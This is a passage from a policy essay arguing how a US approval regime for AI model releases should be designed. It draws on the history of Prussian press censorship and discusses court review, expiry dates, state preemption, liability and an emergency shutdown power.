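Such a rule suits hosted models better than open weights. If a judge took three weeks to decide against a release, the developer could then switch off a hosted model, but it could not recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded. For open weights, a short automatic hold while the court decides is probably unavoidable, and *Freedman* allows one.

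Reasons and appeals are easier to provide than tests. Some reasons will be classified, but American judges already read classified documents in private. The public needs at least a summary, so that officials cannot hide the cases they lose, as Prussian officials could. The Center for American Progress's demand for disclosure addresses this problem.

Its proposed congressional override would be a much weaker check. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto, so an override would normally need two-thirds of both chambers. The safeguard would work better if every restriction on a model ended after a fixed number of days unless Congress or a court extended it.

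### Subjects and expiry dates

The rule's limit to a narrow subject is the safeguard most likely to erode. Prussia's list of sensitive topics kept growing, and an AI incident would create the same pressure to expand the rule. The Center for American Progress warns that, worse, officials could secretly demand changes to what a model tells people as a condition of release. It notes that the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI". Congress could forbid officials to consider the opinions a model expresses and make any refusal on that ground void. The ban would also help the law survive in court by making it look more content-neutral.

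Expiry dates can work. Three surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 when Congress did not renew them by the end date it had set. The press law's five-year term did not end the law because the Federal Assembly extended it without setting a new end date. A legislature can always vote for a similar extension, but it should at least have to do so openly and by a set date.

An expiry date creates a further problem if the federal law has overridden state laws, because the states might have nothing in force once it lapsed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have combined a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. Khan sees a similar gap at the start if Congress overrides California's law before the federal tests exist. LawAI, a group that studies AI and the law, said that the Obernolte–Trahan draft should not pass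 as written, but that a similar bill with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The three main bills before Congress in December avoid the problem by leaving stronger state laws in place.

### Liability and other governments

An AI developer would want the protection from prosecution that the press law gave to approved works, but protecting approved models would do the public more harm than protecting approved publications did. A model's worst behaviour may appear only after release, and a developer would have less reason to look for it if approval protected the developer from all claims. Schiff opposes broad exemptions, OpenAI's plan offers no blanket protection, and the SAFE AI Act would add to developers' liability.

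Approval could reasonably protect a developer from fines for releasing the model, as long as the developer had disclosed everything it knew. Injured people could still sue. But the state should not move the risk to individual reviewers, because they might resign, as Magdeburg's censors tried to do in 1825.

Shared liability made the German rule more effective but more oppressive, because lenient governments had to censor with Vienna in mind. An agreement between the United States and China to control open weights could have the same effect, because each government could ask the other to block models that embarrassed it. Sharing test methods and results would be much less risky than a duty to suppress models. The agreement could limit any such duty to a few dangers that both sides had defined in advance, but it would not cover models from countries that had not signed.

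Within the United States, the risk is that states would repeat each other's reviews, as the Prussian provinces did. This has not happened yet, because California requires a report but not approval. If several states required their own approval, the slowest would determine the national release date, because developers can't easily launch a model in only some states.

### Problems that come from approval itself

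Salaries and expertise would make reviewers' mistakes rarer, but even under a better-designed rule, reviewers would have more reason to refuse a model than to approve it. A reviewer who approves a model that later helps someone attack a hospital will face questions from Congress and the press. The Berlin censor Grano similarly displeased the king by approving one article. If a reviewer refuses a harmless model, hardly anyone will notice, because the people it would have helped will not know that it would have helped them.

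A court would also not see the changes that developers made before applying. Some would serve the rule's purpose, such as removing a model's ability to write exploits, but others would be guesses about what officials disliked. A developer could soften a model's answers about the government, as Heine softened his poem, and there would be no refusal to appeal.

Developers would also need approval for each new model, which would give officials influence over matters the law does not mention, such as a government contract or a critical report. A right to appeal protects only companies willing to use it, and a company with another application pending has good reason to stay quiet, as American software vendors did over encryption licences.

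Congress could reduce these problems by requiring approval for fewer releases. For hosted models, it could rely instead on testing and an emergency power to shut a model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This emergency power would need the same court review as a refusal of approval, because the June 2026 directive was in effect a shutdown order. Approval would then apply only to open-weight models above a measured level of danger, because an order issued after their release would come too late.
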